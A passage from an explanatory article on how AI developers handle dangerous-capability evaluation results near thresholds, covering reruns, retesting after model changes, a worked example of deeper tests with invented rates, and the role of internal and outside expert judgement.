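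None of these provisions specifies how close to a boundary a score must be to require a rerun. The NIST centre behind the January draft, CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November 2026 it requested comments on draft guidance on measuring uplift in trials, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

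### Choosing a response

A rerun is usually the easiest response, but it helps much less when the main doubt is about what the score means than when it is about whether chance affected the score. DualChem, a test from Scale AI, has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, and FedScoop reports that the best models get about 67% right. The standard error for such a score is only 1.9 points. Another run could make the score slightly more precise, but it would not show how much harm a novice could do with the answers.

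Developers also have to decide whether to repeat tests after changing a model. Google ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited tests on the final one. The limited results gave Google no sufficient reason to repeat the full set. Limited testing saves effort, but the tests must be large enough to detect a change that matters.

A deeper test can address doubt about what a result means, but it takes more resources and has its own errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an automated test flags 95 of those along with 270 of the 900 acceptable ones. Among the flagged dangerous models, the deeper test finds clear evidence of danger in 80% and fails to rule it out in 95%. Among the flagged acceptable models, those figures are 10% and 30%.

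| Which models get extra safeguards | Dangerous models without them | Acceptable models with them |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged model | 5 | 270 |
| Flagged models, unless the deep dive rules danger out | 10 | 81 |
| Flagged models, only if the deep dive confirms danger | 24 | 27 |

With these invented rates, adding safeguards to every flagged model misses the fewest dangerous models but puts unnecessary safeguards on 270 acceptable ones. This is reasonable if safeguards impose little burden, or as a temporary measure during the deep dive. If the burden is high, the second rule avoids most of the unnecessary safeguards but misses five additional dangerous models. Requiring proof of danger more than doubles the misses again, so it is hard to justify for severe risks.

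All of these responses rely partly on expert judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a test is sound and what its result implies. Experts can also use evidence that a score leaves out, as with Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts. But their conclusions are harder to check and often come from people who work for the developer. In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.5, for example, none of the 18 employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher. Even if they were a random sample of the staff, up to 15% of all employees could have disagreed.

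Google and OpenAI both provide for consulting outside experts, but each company decides when to do so. A stricter rule would require an outside opinion whenever a result is too close to the threshold to be conclusive, and would have the experts write down, before they see the score, what evidence would change their minds.
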